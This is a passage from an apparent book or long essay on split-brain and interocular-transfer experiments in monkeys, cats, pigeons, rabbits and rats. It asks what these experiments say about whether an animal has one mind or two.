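These results are weaker evidence of two separate learners than they seem. An intact monkey can also learn two opposite rules if a signal shows which one applies, and switching eyes could be that signal. Colwyn Trevarthen removed it by teaching both rules at once.

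His monkeys looked through two small windows at a pair of plastic screens. One projector might show a cross on the left screen and a circle on the right, while a second projector showed the reverse. The light from the two projectors had different polarisation, and a polarising filter in front of each eye blocked one of the two images, so the left eye saw a cross exactly where the right eye saw a circle. If the left screen was correct, the monkey got a peanut for pushing it, and that push counted as choosing the cross for the left eye and the circle for the right. A brain process that pooled the signals from both eyes would have had no rule to learn, because each screen showed both shapes.

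Training continued until the monkey made no more than two errors in twenty trials. Trevarthen then covered one eye at a time to find out what the monkey had learned with each. He ran 32 such experiments on five split-brain monkeys, two of which also had cuts through the roof of the midbrain, below the hemispheres.

In six of the 32 experiments, both eyes appeared to have learned at the same time. The clearest cases were two monkeys that learned to tell a circle from a cross. One made 180 errors with both eyes open before it reached the required standard. It then made three errors with the right eye alone and none with the left, although the two eyes required opposite choices. The other monkey made 27 errors with both eyes open and none with either eye alone. Some of the other cases are less convincing. For example, by the time the monkeys saw a pair of cube drawings, they were solving new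 problems in a few trials, so it was hard to tell whether the second eye had already learned or was learning very fast.

In most of the other experiments, the monkey did well with one eye and poorly with the other. Some monkeys took longer to learn with the weaker eye than they had taken with both eyes open. With further training, the monkeys always learned with the weaker eye too, and could then follow opposite rules with their two eyes. Monkeys given enough training therefore normally end up with two coexisting memories, but they do not normally learn both at the same time.

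Trevarthen compared the split-brain monkeys with intact ones. One intact monkey had learned to push a black button and avoid a white one. Trevarthen then reversed the colours for its left eye only. The monkey could choose correctly only for short periods, apparently by ignoring that eye, and it jumped about, bit its wrists and refused peanuts. The split-brain monkeys hardly seemed to notice the contradiction. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the intact monkey had to give up a rule it had learned, and animals new to the task were no more upset by contradictory pictures than by everything else in the box.

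The double learning also does not show whether the two hemispheres were attending at the same time. A monkey could attend through one eye for a few trials and then through the other, and still learn equally well with both. Trevarthen acknowledged this and proposed flashing the pictures too briefly for attention to switch. Without such a test, even his two best cases fit Bayne's switch model, in which a single stream of consciousness moves between the hemispheres.

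### How the two sides compete

Which eye a monkey learned with depended largely on which hand it used. After the surgery, the right hemisphere receives signals from the right eye and mainly controls the left hand. Two of the monkeys nearly always used the left hand when both eyes were open, and they nearly always learned with the right eye. When Trevarthen covered that eye, they often switched to the right hand. They usually chose at chance in the first trials after a switch, then began to improve. Because the switch came before the improvement, he suggested that it helped cause the learning.

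Covering the better eye did not always give the other side full control. The monkeys' scores sometimes stayed at six to eight correct out of ten for many trials, or jumped suddenly between chance and near perfection. Trevarthen thought that the monkeys might still be attending, on some trials, to the eye that could see nothing. Suppose that a monkey attends to the open eye half the time and is always right, and guesses the rest of the time. Its average score would be

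0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%.

A half-learned rule would give a similar average, so the plateau alone doesn't show that attention was switching. The sudden jumps fit his explanation better, although he admitted he had no conclusive evidence for it.

He also tried a more direct test on one monkey, which had learned to choose the cross with its left eye and the circle with its right. He showed both eyes the same two shapes in the same places and rewarded either choice with a peanut. At first the monkey chose the circle every time. He then covered its right eye for ten trials, and it always chose the cross. When both eyes could see again, it switched irregularly between the shapes, gradually choosing the circle more often. So one rule can take over from the other without an outside prompt, but an undivided animal with two equally rewarding habits might also alternate.

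One half of the brain can also interfere while the other half is doing a task. In *Some effects of non-reinforcement in split-brain monkeys* (Johnson and Gazzaniga, 1971), three monkeys learned a pattern problem with one hemisphere and then received food on only some trials. The untrained hemisphere saw the patterns only on the trials without food. The monkeys became slower and made more errors. The same thing happened when both hemispheres had learned the problem and one of them saw the patterns only on unrewarded trials.

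A hemisphere that receives a picture but never a reward may develop a tendency to hold back, and that tendency could slow the hand. This explanation is simpler than supposing that one subject was getting in another's way, because it doesn't require anyone to want the hand to stop. The experiment does show that the two hemispheres can learn different things about the value of the same pattern.

### Tame with one eye and fierce with the other

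In 1961, Downer showed that an animal's emotions can depend on which eye it uses. His experiment combined the split-brain operation with damage to one temporal lobe, the part of the hemisphere behind the temple.

In the 1930s Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy removed both temporal lobes from monkeys, which made them unusually tame, among other changes. In *Preliminary Analysis of Functions of the Temporal Lobes in Monkeys* they reported that removing one lobe did not produce the full set of symptoms, though some animals became tamer. When the hemispheres are connected, one healthy lobe can apparently compensate for much of the loss of the other.

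In a monkey, Downer cut the chiasm and the commissures of the forebrain and damaged the front of one temporal lobe, including the *amygdala*, a structure important for fear. The monkey was calm around people when it could see only with the eye on the damaged side, but reacted to them with its usual fear and aggression when it could see only with the other eye.

Signals from the eye on the damaged side reached a hemisphere that could no longer connect the sight of a person with danger, and the surgery had removed the route to the healthy amygdala on the other side. This loss of access is enough to explain the result without assuming that the monkey had two minds, one calm and one frightened. The result does not show that fear, once aroused, would have stayed on one side.

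In split-brain people, at least, an emotion aroused in one hemisphere seems to affect the other promptly, probably through the brainstem, even when the second hemisphere doesn't know what caused it (Sperry, 1977, *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*). This is consistent with Downer's result, because if only the damaged hemisphere sees the person, there is no fear to spread. Researchers could test whether emotion spreads this way in a monkey by frightening it through the healthy hemisphere and checking whether it becomes more cautious in a task it sees only through the other.

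### What the operation leaves connected

Outside the testing box, Trevarthen's monkeys with forebrain cuts moved normally and showed no confusion, partly because both hemispheres share one body. Each hemisphere can bring the same object into view by moving the eyes, and both receive touch signals from the face. If one hemisphere turns the head towards a noise, the other receives a new view and new sensations from the neck. These signals could work like the cross-cueing suspected in human patients.

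This kind of unity may be no more than two halves of the brain reacting to the same events. But some experiments suggest that the halves also work together more directly. Myers, Sperry and Miner cut all the main connections between the hemispheres in cats. They then removed the areas for touch and movement from one hemisphere, and most of the areas for vision from the other. The cats could still guide a paw by sight, so signals were probably passing through the brainstem from the half that processed vision to the half that controlled movement. Trevarthen cautions that cats can make some simple visual choices without any visual cortex.

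Sperry also gave split-brain monkeys a problem in which the correct object depended on both its look and its feel. They learned it with the right eye and left hand, then had to learn it from scratch with the left eye and right hand. After that, they could do it almost at once with an eye and hand on the same side. Sperry then removed the touch area from one hemisphere. The monkeys could still solve the problem using the unaffected hand and either eye, even though one of those pairings now seemed to require touch from one hemisphere and sight from the other. Trevarthen could see no explanation except a link through the brainstem. If that is right, a split-brain monkey can still have access unity for some combinations of information, at least once each side has learned the whole task.

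With only its right eye open, one young monkey pushed the left button with its left hand on every trial, whether or not that was correct. After each mistake, it pushed the correct button with its right hand, too late to earn a reward. When Trevarthen blocked the left hand, the monkey made only one error in twenty trials with its right. The picture had reached only the right hemisphere, which mainly controls the left hand. So either the left hemisphere was guiding the right hand with information from the right hemisphere, or the right hemisphere was moving both hands. Either way, the apparent conflict between the hands was not a conflict between two minds with separate knowledge.

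Some learning also passed between the brain halves. Two monkeys that had learned to tell grey from white with the right eye at first made the same choice with the left eye, for which it was wrong. One of them got ten trials in a row wrong, which means it was consistently following a rule. *Double Visual Learning in Split-Brain Monkeys* (Trevarthen, 1962) reports that cutting the midbrain connections stopped similar effects with colour, but not the transfer of simple brightness lessons. Brightness may therefore depend on deeper structures that none of these cuts divided.

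Three of the monkeys could, to some extent, compare the sizes of two circles when each eye saw only one of them. Two did fairly well after an initial drop, while the third was erratic and eventually chose the same side every time. Trevarthen had varied the sizes so that no single size was always correct, but a monkey that saw a very large circle could still have guessed that it was the larger one without comparing the two. This result is therefore less secure than the brightness transfer. Sperry later reviewed the animal work and stated that split-brain animals cannot compare or combine information when part of it goes to one hemisphere and part to the other.

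Whether animals can make such comparisons depends heavily on the smaller connections. According to Sperry, they can do so readily if the surgeon leaves the anterior commissure or a one-centimetre strand at the back of the callosum. The patient of Bekir and colleagues who kept about a centimetre of callosum also passed every test. Sperry estimated that a few hundred thousand fibres might be enough, a tiny fraction of those in a human callosum.

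In 2013 Jill O'Reilly and colleagues scanned the brains of rhesus monkeys before and after surgery to measure *functional connectivity*, the degree to which activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. According to *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, cutting the callosum alone had fairly subtle effects on functional connectivity between the hemispheres, but also cutting the anterior commissure reduced it drastically. So the anterior commissure, a small bundle of fibres, can keep much of the brain's activity coordinated, together with the connections within each hemisphere.

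Coordinated activity doesn't prove that two regions share information, though, because both may be receiving signals from a third. We therefore can't tell from the scans whether a monkey with only its anterior commissure could use a particular memory on both sides. Behavioural tests can show this. In Myers's cats, losing the back third of the callosum was enough to stop visual lessons from transferring, whatever other connections remained.

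Most recent animal work on the callosum has had other aims. Rizzo, Luppino and Borra (2025), in *Qualitative and quantitative analysis of the callosal projections*, traced its fibres in macaques. The callosum connects almost any area of the cortex to its counterpart on the other side, as well as to different areas there and to the opposite *striatum*, a deep structure involved in selecting actions. Cutting it may therefore disturb how the two sides select a movement as well as what each can perceive. In 2026, Cavalcanti, Matsusako and Canabarro, in *A stereotaxic surgical protocol for posterior and total corpus callosotomy*, described a way to cut either the back of the callosum or all of it in rats, for research on epilepsy. Nearly all of a rat's optic fibres cross at the chiasm, so covering one eye is enough to send most visual input to one hemisphere. Researchers could therefore use the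 same surgery to repeat Myers's tests without cutting the chiasm.

### Whether there were two minds before the cut

Sperry concluded that if cats and monkeys are conscious at all, each hemisphere is separately conscious after the operation, because each can perceive, learn and remember independently. He acknowledged that nobody could prove this. The evidence for independent learning and memory is very good, at least for visual patterns. The inference to consciousness is weaker, because an animal might learn a pattern without experiencing it. The evidence also doesn't rule out a single stream of experience that moves between the hemispheres, or two streams that share a mood and perhaps a sense of brightness.

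Some philosophers have gone further and argued that the mind was double all along. Roland Puccetti pointed out that cutting the callosum seems to leave two conscious minds, and that a person who loses either hemisphere to surgery still has one. He inferred that each hemisphere must have had its own mind before surgery. He thought we don't notice because the two normally work in perfect synchrony.

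The inference fails because something can be divisible without already being divided. Building a dam across a pond makes two ponds, but there was only one pond before. Puccetti could answer that a hemisphere, unlike half a pond, has nearly everything a mind needs. But that shows only that each hemisphere could support a mind by itself, not that it did so while millions of fibres linked it to the other. Sperry held that the normal mind is single, and that signals crossing the callosum are part of what makes it up, just like signals within a hemisphere. On his view, the surgery creates two minds rather than revealing two that were already there.

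Sperry's view is not proven either, and one of Myers's experiments complicates it. In some cats he cut only the chiasm and left the callosum whole. What these cats learned through one eye about the general nature of a problem carried over to the other eye. But when he alternately trained the two eyes on problems whose general features contradicted each other, the conflict suppressed the transfer. Myers concluded that signals still crossed the callosum but had no effect when they competed with signals coming directly from an eye. The hemispheres of these cats could therefore hold opposite rules while still connected, and how much they shared depended on what the cats had to learn.

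## Training one eye and testing the other

Myers's cats failed when tested with the untrained eye only after he had cut both the optic chiasm and the corpus callosum. Some healthy animals fail without surgery, and several of the writers on animal minds discussed above take these failures as a sign that such animals are less unified than we are.

### How the test works

Researchers test intact animals the same way as the split-brain cats. They train an animal with one eye covered until it reaches a set standard, or *criterion*, such as 90% correct on two consecutive days, and then move the cover to the trained eye.

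The first trials with the new eye show whether the animal can immediately use what it learned with the other eye. The time it takes to reach criterion again shows whether it kept any of that learning. An animal that starts at chance but learns in half the time shows partial transfer by the second measure and none by the first. Al-Hamdan (1989), in *The Effect of Visual Disconnection of the Cerebellum upon Visual Pavlovian Conditioning*, notes that some researchers use the first measure and others the second, which may account for some of their disagreements.

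Faster learning with the second eye is hard to interpret, because training the first eye also teaches an animal things that have nothing to do with the particular shapes, such as how to work the doors and that looking at the patterns helps. The best control is a group of animals that have had the same amount of practice but whose second eye gets a new problem of equal difficulty. Untrained animals are a weaker control because they lack this general experience.

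Poor performance with the second eye can also have causes that have little to do with whether the two halves of the brain communicate.

| Other reason for failing | Control |
|---|---|
| The picture looks different from the new position | Move the picture by a similar amount for the trained eye and see whether the animal copes |
| The picture falls on a different part of the retina | Use goggles, or hold the head still, so that it falls on the same part in both eyes |
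| The memory is weak | Train well past criterion, and retest the trained eye |
| The eye cover frightens or confuses the animal | Let the animal practise other tasks with the cover on each eye in turn |
| The animal has tied its response to one side or one eye | Let it respond at the picture itself, or teach the bare response to the second eye first |

### Whether birds are natural split-brains

If birds are "natural split-brains", as Birch and colleagues call them, visual signals should not pass easily from one half of a bird's brain to the other.

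In a pigeon, signals from each eye reach the forebrain by two main routes. The *tectofugal pathway* starts from the whole retina and runs through the optic tectum in the midbrain. The *thalamofugal pathway* starts mostly from the part of the retina that looks sideways and runs through the thalamus. It corresponds roughly to the route that leads to the visual cortex in mammals. Both pathways send fibres back across the midline, and commissures also join the two halves of the midbrain. So a pigeon can get a visual signal from one side to the other in several ways without a callosum.

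A pigeon's behaviour shows that some of the connections between the two halves of its brain work. Live Science's *Pirate-Eye Pigeons Reveal How the Brain Talks to Itself* describes a study in which pigeons learned to choose between pairs of colours with one eye covered. All the pigeons could then choose correctly with either eye.

The comparison with split-brain patients is therefore too strong for birds in general. But a particular memory may not cross the midline even though fibres do, and on some tasks pigeons behave much like Myers's cats.

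### Pigeons that see a shape from the side

Each of a pigeon's eyes has two areas of sharp vision, and researchers name the regions around them after the coloured oil droplets in the retina. The *red field* covers the view forward and down, past the beak. According to *Seeing the Forest for the Trees, and the Ground Below My Beak*, a pigeon's eyes turn inward when it looks at something close on the ground, and it uses the red fields to aim its pecks. The *yellow field* covers the upper front and the side, mostly where only one eye can see. Pigeons use it to watch for predators and other pigeons.

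Jiménez Ortega and colleagues trained pigeons to walk up an alley and peck the left or right key depending on a shape. They tested transfer within one eye before testing transfer between the two. Nine birds first learned the task with the screen straight ahead. The experimenters then moved the screen around to one side in ten steps, and at each step trained the bird until it got at least 70% right in four consecutive sessions of twenty trials.

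At most positions the birds scored above 70% in their first twenty trials, so the move hardly affected their performance. At 45 degrees, the average fell to 58%. The birds needed about 302 trials to recover there, compared with an average of 144 at the earlier positions. One bird never got past 45 degrees on either side, and another got past it only on the left.

For a bird at the far end of the alley, 45 degrees is roughly where the shape leaves the red field and enters the yellow one. The changed view of the shape probably doesn't explain the drop, because the steps around 45 degrees were only three to five degrees, and the birds later coped with steps of 13 and 15 degrees inside the yellow field. Three birds did worst earlier, at 29 or 36 degrees. The researchers suggest that these birds looked at the screen from further up the alley, where the shape would leave the red field sooner. That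 is plausible, but the researchers had no way to measure where each bird was looking from.

Eight of the birds went on to the test between the two yellow fields. The experimenters mixed in a few trials without reward or punishment, so that the birds could not learn from them. For each bird, the shape appeared on the trained side in ten of these trials and on the untrained side in another ten. The birds averaged 85% correct on the trained side and 56% on the untrained side.

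The overall score of 56% was above chance only because of pigeon 251, which got all ten right on its untrained side. The other seven birds got 35 out of 70, exactly half. A bird that was guessing would get ten out of ten about once in a thousand attempts, so pigeon 251 was almost certainly not guessing. It also reached criterion within three days of ordinary training on the new side, and the video recordings showed no sign that it was cheating by turning its head. Nobody knows why this bird could do it, though the researchers suggest that its brain may have an unusual division of labour between left and right. At least one pigeon's brain can therefore transfer this kind of learning from one side to the other without a callosum.

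The other seven were still near chance after 800 trials with the new eye. The experimenters kept training five of them. Two birds that had first learned with the right eye learned with the left after 30 and 64 days. Two that had first learned with the left eye never learned with the right, even after 72 days. The fifth reached the standard only in sessions when it turned its head towards the screen.

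The birds' slow learning with the second eye is weaker evidence than the unrewarded trials. With the first eye, they had learned the side view gradually, starting from the front, but with the second eye they had to start with the screen already at the side. They might therefore have learned slowly because the task was harder, and not just because the second eye had no access to the first memory.

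Part of the training did carry over, however. The birds pecked when a shape appeared on the untrained side and stood still when none did. They apparently knew that a shape called for a peck but not which key to choose.

The last experiment moved the screen back from the side to the front. Three birds needed an average of 960 trials, compared with 1,327 when the screen had moved from the front to the side, and the difference was statistically significant in two of them. Previous experience with the frontal task probably doesn't explain the difference, because three other birds that had not done the task with the screen in front for at least a year scored at chance there for 400 trials, although they could still do it with the screen at the side.

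So a pigeon can forget a rule in one part of its view and remember it in another. It is more natural to conclude that a memory can belong to a pathway, and that pathways separate in other places as well as between the hemispheres, than to treat every failure to transfer as a boundary between minds. By that standard, this pigeon would have at least three minds, one for the front and one for each side.

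The researchers propose that a pigeon's visual system shares information where the pigeon needs it to. A pigeon turning to inspect a seed it has noticed from the side needs to carry information from the yellow field to the red one. But if a hawk appears on the left, the half of the brain that receives the image can set off an escape without input from the other half. This would explain why transfer from side to front is a little better than the reverse, although nobody has tested whether species with different needs transfer information differently as a result.

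### Why the same bird can pass and fail

The pigeons in the alley may have failed because of the kind of problem they had, rather than because they saw it from the side. Green and colleagues fitted eight pigeons with goggles that blocked all but the view ahead, so the birds used the same part of the retina throughout. In one kind of problem, one key was green and the other red, and the bird had to peck the green one wherever it was. In the other kind, both keys were the same colour, and red meant "peck right" while green meant "peck left". Each bird had colours in one kind of problem and patterns in the other. In the first two days with the untrained eye, birds averaged 97% on the first kind of problem if they had colours and 85% if they had patterns. On the second kind, the birds did no better than when they first started it.

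Difficulty doesn't explain the difference. Four of the birds took a median of six days to learn the left-right rule with colours and a median of seven and a half days to learn to choose between two patterns, yet only the choice between patterns transferred.

The left-right rule has the same form as the problem in the alley. Shigeru Watanabe and colleagues found that pigeons transferred perfectly when they had to peck the key that showed the stimulus, but not when they had to peck a different key. The pigeons in the alley also saw the shape in one place and pecked in another. Their failure to transfer could come from the yellow field, the left-right rule, or the distance between the shape and the key.

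An earlier experiment separates the first of these from the other two. As Jiménez Ortega and colleagues recount, Mallin and Delius held pigeons' heads still, showed them coloured lights on chosen parts of the retina, and let them answer by moving their jaws. What the birds learned transferred between the eyes when the lights fell in the red field, but not in the yellow field. The yellow field therefore seems to matter by itself, and so does the kind of problem.

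Weak memory is a less likely cause of the failure to transfer. In the 1940s, J. Levine made pigeons jump from a perch to one of two platforms. The wrong platform collapsed and dropped the bird into a net. The birds transferred what they had learned from one eye to the other when the patterns were below their heads, but not when the patterns were in front of them. A. C. Catania, who found transfer in both positions with a different apparatus, suspected that Levine's birds had received too little training or had held their heads so that one eye could not see properly. Graves and Goodale repeated the jumping experiment and found that the failure did not depend on training, posture or task difficulty. Some birds trained on the jumping stand with both eyes open had learned with only one, so wearing an eye cover during training can't be the whole explanation.

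A bird can also fail to show what it knows. Stevens and Kirsch (1980), in *Interocular transfer in pigeons of color discrimination but not motor response training*, taught pigeons to peck a key with one eye covered. The birds' knowledge of the colours transferred to the other eye, but this showed only once birds had learned separately to peck a blank key. Before that, they did not peck at all with the other eye, which might have suggested that nothing had transferred. Xiao and Güntürkün (2009), in *Natural split-brain?*, likewise describe pigeons' memory for the rules of a task as lateralised, or dependent on the side of the brain.

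This suggests that what a pigeon knows about a colour carries over to the other eye more easily than what it has learned to do about it. If so, Green's birds may still have recognised red with the second eye and lost only its link to the right-hand key. This would fit their return to favouring one side, as they had when they first met the problem. The pigeons in the alley fit this pattern only roughly, because they did peck when the shape appeared.

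Transfer from one eye to the other also depends on the reward. In one experiment, chicks transferred a pattern lesson when they worked for food but not when they worked for warmth. The optic nerves and commissures were the same in both cases, so anatomy alone cannot fully explain transfer.

### Rabbits and Dennett's argument

Dennett used the rabbit as evidence that animals may lack a single perceiver. The rabbit is a better test of this than the pigeon in one respect, because it has a corpus callosum, which pigeons lack. Its eyes face sideways, and each sees about 192 degrees, but the two views overlap by only 20 to 30 degrees. At least 90% of the optic fibres cross to the opposite side of the brain.

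M. W. van Hof first tested rabbits in 1970. He taught each rabbit to distinguish vertical from horizontal stripes with one eye, and stripes leaning left from stripes leaning right with the other. When both eyes had reached 90% correct, he swapped the problems between the eyes. The rabbits showed little or no transfer. In *Interocular transfer and overtraining in the rabbit* (1988), van Hof and W. H. de Vos-Korthals reported that training the rabbits well past criterion did not improve transfer, so weak memory probably doesn't explain the failure.

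Rats can usually do a task with one eye after learning it with the other, but they failed in a box with three choices instead of two. Russell, Bookman and Mohn then gave the rats a few trials on a new problem with the untrained eye, and after that the rats could do the original problem with it. The memory had been available all along, but the rats had not yet learned to search the display with that eye. A failure to transfer therefore does not necessarily mean that the memory is unavailable.

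Al-Hamdan tried to remove this obstacle for rabbits. Eight rabbits first learned two problems with both eyes open, then practised each problem with one eye covered at a time. On the first day with a cover, they averaged 15 errors in 50 trials on the first problem, up from no more than five just before. On the second problem they averaged nine. So covering an eye can disrupt a rabbit's performance even when the memory does not have to cross from one eye to the other, and practice reduces the disruption.

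The rabbits then learned a new problem with slanting stripes, using only the right eye, before switching to the left. None could solve it with the left eye straight away. Two began at 70 or 80% but still needed several more days. On average, the rabbits took 344 trials and made 81 errors with the first eye, compared with 263 trials and 54 errors with the second. Four showed a similar pattern with upright and inverted triangles.

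Al-Hamdan attributed the faster learning to general practice. That may be right, but no group learned a new problem of equal difficulty with the second eye, so some memory of the stripes could also have helped. Every rabbit also used its right eye first. This is less of a concern because Elferink and van Hof (1988), in *Binocular and monocular tiltdiscrimination in the rabbit*, trained 28 rabbits on tilted stripes and found that neither hemisphere was systematically better.

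Al-Hamdan also tried a task that required no searching. She trained eight other rabbits to move their third eyelid when they saw a light, which came on just before a mild shock beside one eye. When she moved the light to the other eye, the response again did not transfer immediately. But she was now measuring the second eye's eyelid, which had not been trained. For four of the rabbits, the shock stayed beside the first eye, where it barely moved the second eyelid. A fairer test would be to show the light to the second eye and measure the first eyelid.

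Van Hof suggested that the rabbits may fail because communication is missing within a hemisphere, rather than between the two. A rabbit choosing between patterns points its nose at them, so it sees them with the small part of the retina that sends out uncrossed fibres, and both hemispheres should receive some of the picture. But covering one eye makes a rabbit's eyes drift out of line by about eight degrees, which might move the picture off this area and onto a part of the retina that serves only one hemisphere.

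Other side-eyed mammals transfer more of what they learn from one eye to the other. *Interocular transfer in the hooded rat* (1969) proposes that a rat learning with one eye stores a strong memory in the hemisphere opposite that eye and a weaker one in the other hemisphere, and draws on both when it switches eyes. In *A Mouse Model of Visual Perceptual Learning Reveals Alterations in Neuronal Coding*, 13 mice practised a visual task for 35 days with one eye taped over. Their vision sharpened by 67% in the trained eye and 42% in the other. Some of the second gain could have come from taking the same eye test twice, but the result looks more like partial transfer than none.

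Green and colleagues suggested that transfer might depend on how many optic fibres cross, because cats transferred the left-right rule while pigeons and goldfish did not. Rats and rabbits make this less convincing, because they have about the same small share of uncrossed fibres, yet rats usually transfer and rabbits usually don't. The overlap between the two eyes' fields of view may matter more, as it is wider in rats, at about 80 degrees.

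So Dennett was right that rabbits don't transfer what they learn from one eye to the other, at least when one eye is covered during training. But rabbits that learned with both eyes open could soon use either eye alone, and van Hof and Russell trained normal rabbits to combine different inputs from the two eyes. Failing to transfer a lesson is therefore not a sign that nobody is there to perceive it. If it were, whether a rabbit had a perceiver would depend on whether one of its eyes was covered during training.

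## Giving the two brain halves conflicting, separate or shared tasks

A transfer test shows whether one half of an animal's brain can use what the other half has learned, but only one half has to choose a response at a time. Normally both eyes are open, and the two halves may favour different actions. Researchers can create such a conflict by teaching each eye a different rule, then showing both eyes something for which the rules require different responses. Because the animal has only one body, its response shows how it settles on one action.

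Sometimes one half's rule consistently prevails, which researchers call *meta-control*. *Evidence for interhemispheric conflict during meta-control in pigeons* (Ünver and Güntürkün, 2014) traces the idea to a 1976 experiment with split-brain patients. The patients briefly saw pictures made of two different halves and had to match them to other pictures. When they could choose how to match them, they went by appearance if the right hemisphere was in control and by the object's function if the left was.

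Healthy people show meta-control too. Adam and Güntürkün (2009), in *When One Hemisphere Takes Control*, describe an experiment in which people compared faces. When a face reached both hemispheres, most people's reaction times followed the same pattern as when it reached only the left. So meta-control is not a sign of a divided mind unless nearly everyone's mind is divided. Control doesn't always go to the more capable hemisphere. On one verbal task, people using both hemispheres performed just as they did with the right alone, although they did better with the left alone.

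### How often one half's rule prevails

Adam and Güntürkün looked for meta-control in 14 pigeons, which pecked at a single key with a coloured rectangle behind it. With one eye covered, a pigeon might learn to peck for red and hold back for green. With the other covered, it might learn to peck for cyan and hold back for magenta. The pigeon then saw red joined to magenta, or green joined to cyan, with both eyes open. Each pair combined a colour it had learned to peck for with one eye and a colour it had learned to hold back for with the other.

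Four birds clearly followed the right hemisphere's rule more than the left's, and two did the reverse. The other eight pecked at both combinations to a similar extent. We can't tell from the number of pecks whether these eight compromised on every trial or whether one hemisphere controlled some trials and the other controlled the rest.

The birds also became less accurate on the original colours when both eyes were open. Adam and Güntürkün suggest that the brain half that had not learned a pair of colours interfered with the half that had. But the two-eyed session also mixed the original colours with unfamiliar combinations that never brought food, and this alone could have made the birds less accurate.

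Reaction times might show whether the halves were competing. Suppose that each half works out its answer independently and the first to finish moves the beak. The reaction time is then

T = min(T_left, T_right),

which is the same whether the two answers agree or not. If conflict slows the bird down, the halves must be affecting each other, or their answers must meet at some later stage that has to choose between them.

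Ünver and Güntürkün tested this by giving pigeons a choice between two keys, one above the other. In a conflict trial, each key combined a good colour from one eye's training with a bad colour from the other's. In an easy trial, one key had both good colours and the other had both bad ones. Four of the 11 birds that responded often enough showed meta-control, and three of those four favoured the left hemisphere's rule. The birds took longer to choose in conflict trials than in easy ones, but only in the first session.

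The same thing happened with nine new birds in Ünver, Xiao and Güntürkün (2019), *Meta-Control in Pigeons (Columba livia) and the Role of the Commissura Anterior*. In the first session, the birds took 1.14 seconds on conflicts and 1.03 seconds on easy choices, but the difference almost disappeared after that.

This delay is poor evidence for two separate minds, because two halves with no contact could slow each other down only by pulling on the same muscles. The conflict may not have been between the halves at all, since a pigeon that had learned all four colours with both eyes open might also hesitate when each key had one good colour and one bad one. Without a group of birds trained this way, we can't tell how much of the delay comes from having learned the colours with different eyes.

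Ünver and Güntürkün also recorded where the birds pecked. The birds pecked the bad colours more often when the two good colours were far apart, with the bad ones between them, than when the good colours were close together. The researchers suggest that these pecks were the average of two movements, one planned by each hemisphere.

However, the birds had learned in training that a peck anywhere on the correct key could bring food. A bird that tended to peck near the middle of the screen would therefore hit whichever colours were there, without conflict. The easy trials do not rule this out, because both halves of the correct key had good colours.

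### What a longer series of conflicts shows

After several sessions of conflict tests, Ünver and colleagues cut the birds' anterior commissure, the largest connection between the upper parts of a bird's brain. The three birds that had shown meta-control lost it, and two others began to show it. Reaction times did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the halves conflict only briefly before the faster one controls the response, and that the commissure affects how fast each half is. Earlier recordings had shown that the left half could delay activity in the right half, but the right could hardly delay activity in the left.

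That account fits the results, but the surgery tested it only weakly. The delay had disappeared before the operation, so the experiment couldn't show whether cutting the commissure removes it. All nine birds had the operation, so the experiment also couldn't show how many would have changed without it.

Later work shows that meta-control can change considerably without surgery. In *Dynamics and development of interhemispheric conflict solving in pigeons*, Manns, Haselhuhn and Freund (2025) gave 20 birds many more trials, an average of 882 conflict choices per bird with both eyes open. Only 30% of the birds showed meta-control in the first session, about the same share as in most earlier experiments, but 65% did over all the sessions. The left hemisphere's rule prevailed in nine of these birds and the right's in four.

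Over time, the birds also responded to conflicts more slowly and less often. This makes it unlikely that meta-control is mainly a way to react quickly in new situations. The conflict choices never brought food, so the birds may have been giving up on them and falling back on a favourite choice when they did respond. If so, one half of the brain was not necessarily getting better at overruling the other.

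Pigeons can also settle conflicts without measurable delay. In Manns, Otto and Salm (2021), *Pigeons show how meta-control enables decision-making in an ambiguous world*, pigeons learned to pick out photographs of cats with one eye and dogs with the other. With both eyes open, they then had to choose between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog. When the photographs were familiar, seven birds significantly favoured the animal that one hemisphere had learned to pick. The birds chose as quickly as they did when one photograph showed both animals and the other showed neither. They were slower with new photographs, at least partly because they had to work out what the photographs showed.

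### Whether each half knows only its own rule

When Manns and her colleagues covered one eye during the conflicts in the 2025 experiment, individual birds tended to favour the same colours whichever eye was open. The correlation between their left-eye and right-eye preferences was 0.74. A bird looking with its left eye might therefore prefer the colours it had learned with its right. The researchers had expected each bird to follow the rule it had learned with the open eye, because the hemisphere connected to that eye had the more direct view.

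The researchers conclude that the dominant half can control a choice even when it doesn't receive the picture directly, and that the two halves communicate more than most people had thought. But both halves may simply have learned all the colours, in which case a bird that likes red best would choose red with either eye. Green and colleagues' pigeons easily transferred colour choices of this kind from one eye to the other.

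The experimenters gave different birds different colours, so that a preference common to all pigeons wouldn't look like the dominance of one hemisphere. But each bird could still have its own favourite colour, and most of the evidence for meta-control comes from individual birds. Equal success in training doesn't rule out favourites either, because a bird that always picks the correct colour in each training pair may still prefer one correct colour to the other.

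On either explanation, these pigeons did not have two isolated minds, one behind each eye. If they had, the half connected to the open eye should have followed its own rule. The results fit an integrated mind with ordinary preferences, or two halves that strongly influence each other. They also fit two closely cooperating subjects, as Birch and colleagues imagine, but give no particular reason to think each bird contains two subjects.

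### A problem that neither half can solve alone

In a conflict test, an animal can succeed by ignoring one half of its brain. Manns and Römling (2012), in *The impact of asymmetrical light input on cerebral hemispheric specialization*, gave pigeons a problem for which they needed what both halves had learned. The birds searched for maize in cups of coloured grit. The five colours formed a ranking, from A at the top to E at the bottom, and the maize was always under the higher-ranked colour of a pair. Each eye learned only half of the ranking:

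- one eye learned that A beats B and B beats C
- the other eye learned that C beats D and D beats E

With both eyes open, the birds then had to choose between B and D, which they had never seen together. Each colour had been the right choice against one neighbour and the wrong choice against another, so neither half's experience with its own colour was enough to settle the choice. A bird could work out that B was right by combining the two lessons, to choose B over C and C over D.

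The 14 normal pigeons chose B significantly more often than D, whichever hemisphere had learned the top of the ranking. Eight pigeons from eggs incubated in the dark did not reliably choose B, although they had learned the original pairs just as well with each eye. They also failed to choose reliably between A and C, each of which had always been the winning colour for one eye. But they could choose A, which had always won, over E, which had always lost.

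*Light experience and hormone levels in chick embryo affect posthatching behaviour* explains that in the last days before hatching, a chick embryo's body covers its left eye, while its right eye lies next to the air sac, where light can reach it. The light makes some of the right eye's visual pathways develop earlier. The resulting brain is *lateralised*, meaning that its two sides do somewhat different jobs. Incubating the eggs in the dark prevents some of these differences, and lighting the left eye instead can reverse them.

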